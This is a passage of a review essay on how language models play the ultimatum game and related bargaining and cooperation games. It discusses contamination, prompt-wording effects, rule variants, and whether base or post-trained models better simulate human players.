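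The positive results are somewhat stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 offered more in the ultimatum game even though the game's instructions contained more forceful arguments for a low offer. They may have reasoned about rejection, but they may also have remembered that people offer more in this game. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contains both. In the two examples Polachek and colleagues print, the model recalls that people often reject offers below 20% and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40%. It also considers whether the experimenters want it to follow their advice. It offers 5 of the 20 rupees both times, although its most common offer in the experiment was one rupee.

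The reasons a model gives for an answer need not mention where the answer came from, so they can fail to reveal contamination. Araujo and Uhlig rely on such reasons when they conclude that copying the experimental literature plays little or no role in their models' answers. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning did identify the game and use the published results, though it then included arguments for and against following them.

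### Stakes and repeated queries

In Meghalaya, people's average offers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, from 6% to zero. Opus 4.5 offered 37% of 200 rupees and 8% of 2,000. Kimi K1.5 offered 19% of 2,000 rupees but only 0.5% of both 200 and 20,000. It's hard to see what attitude to money would produce such jumps. The models may be responding to particular numbers in the prompt, which people probably wouldn't do.

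Unlike the people in Meghalaya, most models also offered less when they already had money, which the prompt set at 493 rupees. Offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5.

The large number of queries makes these results look more certain than they are. Sonnet 4.5 answered 40% in all 300 ultimatum queries at 200 rupees, which shows that it responds consistently to that wording but isn't comparable to 300 people making the same choice. More queries reduce the error in the average answer to one prompt, but they can't show how the model would answer a different prompt, and the biggest differences are between prompts.

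GPT-5 offered 45% in the Meghalaya game, and GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in the other experiment. The models differ in size, and the prompts differ in currency, length and advice, so neither figure is a general result for the GPT-5 family.

### Generosity and cooperation in other games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. It covers the ultimatum game only briefly and gives no table of offers by model. The proposer divided 100 tokens, and Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Most of the games ran for ten rounds with a full record of earlier moves, and the paper does not list the ultimatum game among the exceptions. In a repeated game, a responder can reject a low offer to get a better one later, so these offers are not directly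 comparable with those in a single-round game.

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated in ten other games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which players pay into a shared fund. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's largest models cooperated most and OpenAI's newest small models least, so developers whose models cooperated more also seem to have models that offered more in the ultimatum game.

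The connection between cooperation and offers is weaker among Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger models about 70%, but their offers were all within ten points of each other. Part of the gap in cooperation may come from the opponents, since a model that returns cooperation will cooperate less often with uncooperative partners. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other language models. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku's.

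Affonso argues that cooperation and hard bargaining are separate traits. The evidence comes from a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. When models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% on average, however cooperative they were elsewhere. Affonso concludes from this that a model that cooperates 70% of the time does not demand less. But only the 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time, so the comparison left out the models that cooperated around 70% of the time.

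Two Claude models appear in both this study and that of Polachek and colleagues, which allows a more direct check. Both studies show how the models play when the other player can no longer punish them. In the bargaining study this is the dictator game, and in the repeated games it is the tenth and last round, after which the opponent cannot retaliate.

Opus 4.5 gave 19% in the ultimatum game and only 3% in the dictator game, so it seems to share mainly to avoid rejection. Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. But in the repeated games, Sonnet's cooperation fell from 61% in the ninth round to 32% in the last, while Opus's fell only from 65% to 56%. The bargaining results alone would have suggested a larger fall for Opus.

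This comparison covers only two models under very different instructions, and each had only one trial per combination in the repeated games. It is still a reason not to treat strategic sophistication as a fixed property of a model. Offers vary too, with Opus 4.5 averaging 19% under the Meghalaya instructions, while Affonso reports 40 to 50% for Anthropic's models.

Results also go out of date quickly. The cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models of the same generation also differ, and GPT-5.4, which is larger than GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 48% of the time. The newest models in the three studies are from early 2026, and given these shifts, there is no reason to expect their successors to make the same offers.

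### Whether a generous model is a poor delegate

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that generous models may be unsuitable for firms that want to maximise profit. That is clearly true of a model that tells its user to keep $1 out of $10. The 92% offers of Llama 3.3 70B are less relevant, because it made them when playing for itself, with no user's money at stake. When it advised a person, it often suggested offers so low that a human responder might reject them.

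People who delegate a decision may want more than the highest payoff. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate how appropriate various decisions were, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The final samples had 2,658 people in total. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would approve of.

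In the British study, participants rated how appropriate each of the 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was in a dictator game. Half of them read that a person had made the division, and the rest read that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate, but participants judged the model more harshly than the person for giving any amount from £0 to £7. The difference was 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for giving £5. Since an equal split isn't stingy, part of the reaction must be to a model making the decision at all. The penalty was still larger on average for low offers than for high ones.

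The American study asked participants how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. Participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. This difference grew from 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 to 0.17 for an offer of 10. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people dislike a model being too generous at the expense of the person it represents.

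That interpretation supports Araujo and Uhlig on offers above half, but only indirectly, because participants rated the rejection and not the offer. They may have thought that a model offering 9 out of 10 had made a mistake that the responder shouldn't profit from, or they may have cared less about the feelings of a proposer who had left the decision to a machine.

For offers up to half, survey respondents instead favour larger offers. They consider an equal split the most appropriate choice for a model in the dictator game, and they judge a model more severely than a person for giving less. An offer of 40 to 50% is also close to the most profitable one against typical human responders, so a model that recommends it serves a user who wants money about as well as one who wants to be fair. GPT-5 mini's advice to offer another person about 3% would serve neither kind of user.

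How a model should play for a user also depends on whether people treat its offers differently from a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and generous ones less often. Their own participants gave the opposite judgement about generous offers, but they were rating what is appropriate, with no money of their own at stake in the game. If people do reject an AI's low offers more often, a selfish user should want the model to offer more than the user would in person.

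## What happens when the rules or the wording change

A model that has memorised how to play the ultimatum game may keep playing the same way when the rules change, whereas a model that works out its strategy should adapt. Researchers can test this by altering the game while keeping the model fixed. The altered versions are rarer than the standard game in the text that models learn from, but they are not strictly held-out games, because the researchers don't train the model.

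### Adding a turn

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, compared GPT-4's play in the standard ultimatum game with its play in a version that has one more turn. They used NegotiationArena, a platform they built on which language models bargain by exchanging messages and offers. The players divide 10 units. In the longer version, the first player makes an offer, the second player accepts it or makes a counteroffer, and the first player then accepts or rejects the counteroffer. If the first player rejects it, both get nothing.

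We can solve this game by working backwards from the last turn, assuming that a player prefers 1 unit to nothing. On turn three, the first player accepts any counteroffer of at least 1 unit. The second player can therefore get 9 units by offering 1 on turn two, so has no reason to accept less than 9 on turn one. The first player can offer 9 straight away or make a lower offer and receive the counteroffer of 1. Either way, the first player ends up with 1 unit and the second with 9, the reverse of the standard game. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), which describes a program for playing bargaining games, gives the general rule that whoever would make the last offer can claim the whole sum. If delay reduces the payoffs only slightly, each added turn shifts the advantage to the other player.

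Bianchi and colleagues chose the offers themselves because GPT-4 might never have made very low ones. They presented each amount from 0 to 10 units to the deciding player 20 times. In the standard game, the second player responded to the only offer. In the longer game, they fixed the second player's counteroffer and recorded the first player's response on turn three.

In the standard game, GPT-4 accepted positive offers of every size almost 100% of the time. In the three-turn game, its acceptance rate fell as the offer became less fair, even though 1 unit was still better than nothing. The rates are imprecise because there were only 20 trials per amount, but Bianchi and colleagues describe the change as drastic.

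GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes named the ultimatum game. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the textbook rule of accepting any positive offer, but conclude that it did not fully generalise this rule to the new game. In an appendix, they call such recognition rare and wonder whether models instead copy how people usually play, accepting splits of around 70–30. We therefore can't predict how a model will play just from knowing that it recognises the game, since it would accept 1 unit if it followed the textbook but refuse if it followed the experiments.

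### Why GPT-4 might have refused

Bianchi and colleagues measured acceptance on the third turn, where the player only has to compare a positive amount with zero. Only the first two turns require thinking ahead, so the result is not a failure of backward reasoning. GPT-4 faced the same choice in both games but responded differently.

One possible reason is that, by turn three, the second player has already turned down an offer. If the first player offered 5 units and got a counteroffer of 1, the first player may refuse it in retaliation, as a person might.

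The three-turn version of NegotiationArena's ultimatum game also changes whether the deciding player owns the money. The first player starts with all of it in both versions. In the standard version the second player decides, and because that player starts with nothing, any accepted offer is a gain. In the three-turn version the first player decides, and accepting a counteroffer that leaves it 2 of its 10 units means handing over 8. The platform makes each model restate its resources in every message, which may have made accepting look even more like a loss.

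GPT-4 may also have misunderstood when the game ended, and a player who wrongly expects another turn has a good reason to refuse 1 unit. Bianchi and colleagues report that all their models had some trouble with the rules, such as the rule that accepting an offer ends the game. They asked models to write down the turn number to reduce such mistakes.

Finally, adding a third turn makes the game look more like haggling, which may have led GPT-4 to replace one memorised rule with another. When it played both buyer and seller in a separate price negotiation, each side tended to propose the midpoint of the last two prices, even when this made little sense. If the buyer valued the object at about ten times its production cost, GPT-4 answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer.

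Bianchi and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They could have kept the three turns but given the money to neither player at the start, or had a random device choose the counteroffer. They could also have examined opening offers, which require backward reasoning. In their eight-turn version, the first player makes the last possible offer. Among games that didn't end in a tie, that player nearly always got the larger share unless it was GPT-3.5. This fits both the equilibrium and a simple advantage from going first. The three-turn game would distinguish the two, because a first player who reasons backwards knows that the second player has the advantage.

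### Paying the responder to reject

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used fixed offers to test a different rule change on 12 small models with public parameters, most of them newer than that version of GPT-4. The players divided 100 points, and under the changed rule a responder who rejected an offer received 40. A responder who wants as many points as possible should then reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it.

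Each model responded to nine offers between 10 and 50 points, with 20 games per offer, under both sets of rules. In an earlier version of the test, the models responded to offers from copies of themselves, and most never saw an offer between 30 and 40 points, the only range where the new incentive and the usual human threshold of about a third lead to different answers.

| How the boundary between rejected and accepted offers changed | Models |
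|---|---|
| Moved to where the payment puts it | 1 |
| Moved towards it, but only part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Appeared for the first time, near the human threshold | 1 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| No clear boundary under the new rules | 3 |

The model that adjusted correctly was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one in the group with special training in step-by-step reasoning. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 or more. One model is too few to show that the reasoning training made the difference, especially as Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the four Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

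Qwen3-32B is the model most likely to have relied on recall. In the standard game it had no clear boundary between the offers it accepted and those it rejected. Under the new rules it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than if it had rejected them. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold.

A partial adjustment, however, isn't always a mistake. Qwen3-14B's highest rejected offer rose from 25 to 33, whereas a payoff maximiser would also reject 37. An inequality-averse responder with α = 0.6 and β = 0.55 would behave as Qwen3-14B did if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. Refusing leaves this responder 40 points ahead, which is worth 40 − 0.55 × 40 = 18. That is more than the value of accepting 33, which is 33 − 0.6 × 34 = 12.6, but less than the value of accepting 37, which is 37 − 0.6 × 26 = 21.4.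 The same parameters predict that this player rejects 25 and accepts 30 in the standard game and offers half as proposer, as Qwen3-14B did. A few thresholds can't establish either that the model has this preference or that it failed to compute a strategy.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognised the experiment. Their answers did not predict how they played. This weakens the case for treating recognition as a sign that a model is playing from memory, at least in models of this size.

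All 12 models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so the test gives little evidence about today's largest models. It also did not include the three-turn game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does not repeat the comparison made with GPT-4 either, because it examines more complicated supply-chain bargaining in which the parties have private information. It points out that people bargain well through calculation, norms and communication rather than strict backward induction. A model could therefore miss the equilibrium of a three-turn game and still play much as a competent person would.

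### Rejecting an offer without punishing the proposer

In the standard game, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 also costs the proposer the other $8. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, used a version in which the proposer keeps the $8 even if the responder rejects the offer. They wanted to set the game in everyday situations, such as one friend sharing money with another, and found it extremely difficult to invent convincing reasons why the proposer would also lose their share after a refusal.

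With this change, refusing no longer punishes the proposer, which removes most of the usual explanations for refusing. A payoff maximiser still accepts $2. Inequality aversion now also favours acceptance, because refusing widens the gap between the players from $6 to $8. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth −8α, so accepting is better for every α of zero or more. A responder who wants to hurt an unkind proposer can't do so by refusing.

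Chan and colleagues found that, among the GPT-3 models OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones were more likely to recommend rejecting a stingy offer, even though refusing hurt only the responder. GPT-3 models without that training showed little change with size. Aversion to unequal payoffs can't explain the trend, because refusing made the payoffs more unequal. The recommendations may reflect the idea that accepting an insulting offer is undignified, or the models may have carried over the familiar rule that people reject unfair offers without accounting for the changed effect of a refusal.

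A third possibility is that refusing protects the responder's reputation, since a responder who refuses now may get better offers if the two meet again. Chan and colleagues tested this by saying the interaction would happen once, saying it would repeat endlessly, or saying neither, and found no significant difference in behaviour. But when they discussed some of the scenarios with one of the models, its answers often gave the value of a good relationship as a reason to cooperate, even though the scenarios did not mention future meetings. Those answers may have rested on an assumption that people who know each other will meet again.

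The results show that some models recommend rejecting stingy offers even when rejection punishes nobody. They don't show whether the rule change affects the models' choices, because the models weren't tested on the same scenarios under the standard rules. A model that rejected stingy offers more often under the standard rules would be taking the punishment into account, whereas equal rejection rates would mean that its refusals didn't depend on punishing the proposer. The results also don't give a minimum acceptable offer, because the models only chose whether to accept or reject a stingy one.

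Some refusals might be reactions to a confusing scenario. Chan and colleagues collected 101 usable scenarios from people and 115 from a GPT-3 model for the dictator and ultimatum games together. Human checkers had rejected 71% of the model's attempts, often because the proposer had no right to divide the item. After a small recheck, Chan and colleagues estimated that 28% of the approved scenarios were still faulty.

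### Changing the persona or the answer format

Wording can also change a model's answer when the rules stay the same. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the minimum they would accept out of $100. Under the basic prompt, which told the model it was a helpful assistant, GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also gave lower minimums than people do on average, while DeepSeek-V3 did not differ significantly from people.

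They then gave the models 14 personas. Eight changed a word or phrase about the assistant's sex, age, education or ethnicity, and six gave it an occupation with a list of typical tasks. For the minimum acceptable offer, 29 of the 56 combinations of model and persona (51.8%) showed a statistically significant difference from the basic prompt. This was the highest proportion among the five decisions they studied, compared with 12.5% for contributions to a shared fund. Across all five decisions, occupations had a significant effect in 48.3% of comparisons, and the other personas in 26.3%.

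Wang and colleagues also replaced the open question with 21 options, from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. This significantly changed the results for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision across all the games (55%). As responder, GPT-4o had to change its answer whatever its preference, because its earlier answer of $1 was no longer an option and the nearest options were $0 and $5.

These percentages measure how often wording mattered, but not how much. Wang and colleagues plot the individual shifts, but their summary only counts the statistically significant ones. When a model gives nearly the same answer 100 times, even a shift of a dollar or two can be significant, so the count of 29 could include both trivial and very large changes. The researchers tested other changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the worked example or the payment rule, only in a separate set of budgeting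 tasks. The responder's prompt included an example in which the responder accepts $40, and no one has varied that example to see whether it influences the minimum.

Offers show the size of these effects more clearly. As described earlier, Polachek and colleagues moved the average offers of three models by 15 to 30 percentage points by repeating one sentence. Bin Tareaf presented the same information in different layouts, which gave the models no new reason to be generous or stingy, and found that the average offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B varied by 48 and 49 points. Several other models' offers did not change at all. These figures are rough because each layout had only two batches of 50 games.

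### How large a change after training must be

A small difference between a trained model and its control can be real for the prompt they share and still not appear with another prompt. When a comparison involves two different prompts, a change in offer share of less than about 15 points is no larger than the effect of repeating one sentence in the prompt, and 30 points is still within the known range of wording effects. For the most sensitive small models, 50 points would be a safer minimum for attributing a change to something other than wording.

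A study can detect much smaller changes by using many wordings. For each wording, the researcher subtracts the control's average offer from the trained model's, then averages these differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of s across k wordings, the standard error of their average is s/√k. If s is 15 points, for example, the average must exceed about 11 points with 10 wordings, or about 5 points with 40, to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. Detecting the 3-point effect in the earlier invented example would take about 100 wordings. If changing the wording shifts the trained model's and the control's offers by similar amounts, s will be smaller and the study will need fewer wordings.

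The same method works for the minimum acceptable offer, but the starting point matters more. GPT-4o's minimum is already $1, so training that made the model more accepting could hardly lower it. A rise to $5 could come from the answer format alone if the options go up in steps of $5. A rise to $20 that persists with open-ended questions and several personas would be much harder to attribute to wording.

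## Models as stand-ins for human players

A researcher who wants to know how people would play a new game could save a lot of money by using a language model instead of recruiting people. The model might reproduce human play when asked to imitate people, or the researcher might fit a method to people's play in some games and use it to predict their play in others. The second approach is the better test of strategic generalisation, but researchers have mostly used the ultimatum game to study imitation.

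### Asking a model to imitate people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave OpenAI's GPT models a story about two people playing the game. In one version, Mr. Wagner has $10 to split, takes $6 for himself and offers Ms. Huang $4. The story stops just before she decides, and the researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names, which combined the titles Mr. and Ms. with 500 surnames from five racial groups.

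With the largest of the five models, the simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to how people behave. With the smaller models, they accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate. Since all five models had the same prompts, the prompts alone did not produce the human pattern.

The names had a large effect. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have often found differences between men and women, though not always in the same direction. An average curve can match human data even when the differences between the simulated people are badly wrong, so the match is weak evidence that the model can simulate a particular group.

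Aher and colleagues also ran three other classic experiments. They assumed that all four were described in the models' training data, and wrote new versions of the other three with new sentences, questions or scenarios. They did not write a new version of the ultimatum game, so its acceptance curve is the result most open to the objection that it reflects contamination.

The curve is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4o would accept $1. GPT-4o was answering as a helpful assistant, whereas the older model was predicting what Ms. Huang would do. A model can predict that people will refuse $1 and still accept it when it is the player.

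Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, combined the two by telling GPT-4 to pretend to be a human player. Each proposer faced the same responder for five rounds, with $100 to divide in each round. Every prompt listed payoff maximisation and strategic thinking among the player's features, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Guo simulated 100 games for each pairing. The last row gives the averages from the meta-analysis of human experiments described earlier.

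| Proposer | Responder | Average offer share | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| Selfish | Fair | 30.9% | 17.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| Fair | Fair | 40.3% | 4.4% |
| People | People | 40.4% | 16.2% |

Guo points out that the fair proposers' offers are very close to the human average. But no pairing matches both the average human offer and the human rejection rate, and neither does a mix of pairings. The average offer in a mix would be 40% only if almost all the pairs were fair, and fair pairs rejected only 4.4% of offers.

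The comparison with people is also loose because GPT-4 played five rounds, while most human experiments last one. GPT-4's stated reasons often referred to later rounds. Many responders accepted low offers in the first two rounds on the grounds that better ones would follow. Rejections peaked in the third round, when some responders gave as their reason that refusing might improve later offers. Rejections also varied with the previous offer, which doesn't exist in a one-round game. Fair responders facing selfish proposers rejected 37% of offers that were lower than the previous one, but only 4% of higher ones.

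### Base models and post-trained models

Both studies used post-trained models rather than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Aher and colleagues had reason to suspect that post-training makes simulations worse. When they asked newer models to simulate people guessing obscure facts, such as the melting point of aluminium, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer.

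Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base and post-trained versions in 120 pairs of models with public parameters, each pair from a single developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. They gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, and took its probabilities for the possible answers as its prediction. The version whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. They left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid answers, or in which neither model predicted people well, so the totals differ between games.

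| Human decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, second round onwards | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games with two choices per player | 14 | 57 |
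| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the first four rows, base models had 213 wins and post-trained models had 22. The chat format that post-trained models usually receive doesn't explain this gap, because base models won by about five to one when both versions received plain text and by a similar margin when both received the chat format. Telling the models to be selfish or fair, or to predict what a human would do, also made little difference. In bargaining and price negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten ways of writing the prompt.

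The number of wins makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because related models tend to make similar errors. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. But the base versions won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and both get nothing if they run out of rounds. The human players played one role against a language model, without being told what their opponent was. Post-trained models were better than base models at predicting how people responded in the first round, but base models were much better in later rounds.

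One possible explanation is that base models are good at continuing patterns, so they predict that a player will repeat earlier choices. This could help in the prisoner's dilemma, where some players cooperate repeatedly and others don't. It would help less in bargaining, where accepting ends the game, so all of a player's earlier answers must have been refusals. Base models still won almost every bargaining comparison from the second round onwards, so they probably use more of the history than the player's own past answers.

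### What post-training may change

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of rather than what people do. They point to a known result about reward training that includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In its ideal form, this training gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / b),

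where b is larger when the penalty is stronger. Suppose a base model gives a 60% probability to accepting an offer and 40% to rejecting it. If accepting earns one more point of reward and b is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The probability of rejection falls from 40% to about 8%. A researcher who used the trained model as a simulated responder would then see far too few rejections.

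This cannot be the whole explanation, however. If training increased the odds of acceptance by the same factor for every offer, the model would still rank offers the same way by likelihood of acceptance. It would probably keep much of its correlation with human decisions, even though its acceptance rates were too high. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation between base and post-trained models was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest. A gap this large suggests that post-training also changes which offers the model predicts people will refuse. Because correlation doesn't measure whether the overall acceptance rate is right, a base model with a higher correlation could still predict far too many or too few refusals.

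The word "normative" in the title also covers both behaviour that human raters approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, and the rational solution of game theory. These standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where raters may prefer cooperation but the equilibrium is to defect. Across the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Post-training seems to have moved predictions in these games towards the equilibrium, which a general shift towards kindness would not explain.

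The ultimatum game was not among the games in this comparison, and it is hard to say whether base or post-trained models would predict it better. The game has no history, which should favour post-trained models, since they did better in one-shot games and in the first round of bargaining. But Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-trained models do better where people stay close to the standard solution. That should favour base models here, since responders who reject 20% of the sum depart from that solution. Testing the pairs of models on human responses to single offers would help separate the two explanations. The first round of bargaining can't replace this test, because a player who refuses there can usually expect another round.

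Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach the broader conclusion stated in their title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The one-shot games and lotteries are exceptions, at least for predicting choices. They also count against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, since general damage should make its predictions worse everywhere.

None of this tests Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that post-training makes a model's own offers more generous. Shapira and colleagues had models predict people's choices between two or three options, and never asked a model to divide a sum. They also could not include the leading commercial models, whose base versions are not public.

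### Fitting prompts to one game and predicting another

Manning and Horton try the harder task of predicting how people will play games not used in the fitting. They leave the model, GPT-4o, unchanged and fit only its prompts. They write candidate prompts based on a theory of how people decide, and find the mixture of prompts that best reproduces human choices in one game. They then test the mixture on related games with different payoffs that people have also played. If it predicts people's choices better than GPT-4o does without special instructions, they use it on games that nobody has played.

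Their main example is the money-request game, in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one shekel less than the opponent's. A player who doesn't think about the opponent requests 20. One who expects the opponent to request 20 requests 19, one who expects 19 requests 18, and so on. The candidate prompts describe how many of these steps a player takes, so they give the model an assumption about its opponent as well as a way to reason.

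Without such prompts, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of runs, while the most common human requests were 17 and 18. The best-fitting mixture gave 47% of the weight to players who take one to three steps and 34% to players who take zero to five. Manning and Horton measured the mismatch between the model's requests and people's requests by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3. It also fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28 in two variants with different payoffs, whose human results they had not used for fitting.

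They also fitted prompts that had nothing to do with strategic reasoning. A mixture of players who each always request the same number matched people perfectly in the original game but failed to match them in the variants. When the candidates were historical figures, the fitting procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar, and the resulting mixture did barely better than GPT-4o without instructions, even in the original game.

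The largest test used the random sample of 1,500 new games described earlier. On average, the choices people made were 1.54 times as probable under the fitted mixture as under GPT-4o without instructions, 1.48 times as probable as under an established model of limited reasoning, and 1.38 times as probable as under Nash equilibrium, but only 1.22 times as probable as under random guessing. GPT-4o without instructions and both theories therefore did worse than random guessing, even though Manning and Horton had mixed some random play into most of the predictions. The fitted mixture does carry over to new games, but its lead over these rivals is partly due to how poorly they predicted people's choices.

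### From dictator games to games with a second mover

A second application by Manning and Horton is closer to the ultimatum game. They fitted prompts to six dictator games from a 2002 study by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one person chooses between two ways of splitting money with another. In each prompt, a player had scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff. The fitted population had three types of player. In these six games, the average gap between the share of people and the share of simulated players who chose a given option fell from 0.42 to 0.20.

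They then tested the same three types on 20 two-stage games. Person A either takes a fixed division or lets Person B choose between two others. Person B chooses without knowing what Person A did.

| Decision | Average error, GPT-4o without instructions | Average error, fitted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Person B | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Person A's decision is more interesting than B's because it depends on what B is likely to do. The dictator games had no second decision to predict, and the fitted ratings covered preferences but not beliefs, so any expectations the simulated players had about B must have come from GPT-4o. This looks like some transfer from games with one decision to a game with two.

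The improvement is large partly because GPT-4o's original predictions were so poor. Their error was 0.52, while a constant guess that 50% of people will choose each option can never be wrong by more than 0.50. A population of three types also tends to give less extreme predictions than a single model that almost always makes the same choice, and less extreme predictions are more accurate when people are divided. Comparing the fitted prompts with the 50% guess would show how much of the gain comes from this alone. The human results were published in 2002, so they may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

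If one of B's options in a two-stage game gave both players nothing, B would face the same choice as an ultimatum game responder with a single fixed offer. But Manning and Horton call these games two-stage dictator games, and the errors above are averages over all 20, not estimates for the ultimatum game. The errors also don't show whether the method could predict an offer, since Person A cannot choose how much to offer.

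In another test, 494 people played eight new games in which one player chose between two divisions among three people. The fitted prompts again predicted people's choices better than GPT-4o without instructions, whose average error was 0.26. Nobody could respond to the division in these games, so the games tested preferences rather than strategy.

### Behavioural profiles

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start with records of individual people's behaviour. One language model reads a player's record and rates features of their behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each rating. A second model uses these ratings to simulate a player. The researchers identified the features that helped most in one set of experiments, then tested the same features against new participants under new rules.

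They did this separately for three kinds of game. In public-goods games, players pay into a fund that benefits the group. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. The third kind is the money-request games that Manning and Horton generated. The ultimatum game was not used for fitting or testing, so this study gives no error figure for it.

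In the scores below, 100 means the simulation matched the human results about as well as a second group of people would, and zero means it did no better than a simple reference, such as choosing at random. The general personas are descriptions of people from other datasets, and the table gives results for the best of three collections.

| Game | What changed in the test | No profile | Best general personas | Best single feature |
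|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 new designs | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining | Four kinds of chip instead of two or three | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 |
| Money requests | 884 new payoff designs | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 |

A single well-chosen feature made a large difference. In public-goods games, this was how sharply players cut their payments after others behaved badly, and in bargaining it was how many chips they tried to trade at once. Adding all the other features brought no clear benefit, and in bargaining it lowered the score to 53.1. This fits an earlier finding by Binz and colleagues, as reported by Na and colleagues, that adding demographic and questionnaire answers to prompts barely improved predictions of individual responses.

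The bargaining score covers only part of what matters in the ultimatum game, because it compares how much of the possible gain from trade the players achieved, regardless of who received it. An accepted offer of 10% would count as just as successful as an accepted offer of 50%. The two profile features closest to a responder's behaviour also made the simulations worse than having no profile. These were how readily a player accepted profitable offers and how much a player needed to gain before accepting, which resembles a minimum acceptable offer. The simulating model may have applied these ratings too rigidly, or the ratings may have been inaccurate. Na and colleagues did not check most of them against human judgements.

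The money-request score has a different weakness: it pools the requests from all games that share a bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared simulated and human choices game by game, the model matched people more closely without a profile. With profiles, it made about the right mix of high and low requests, but in the wrong games. A simulated responder could fail in the same way if it rejected 16% of offers, as people do on average, but rejected the generous ones.

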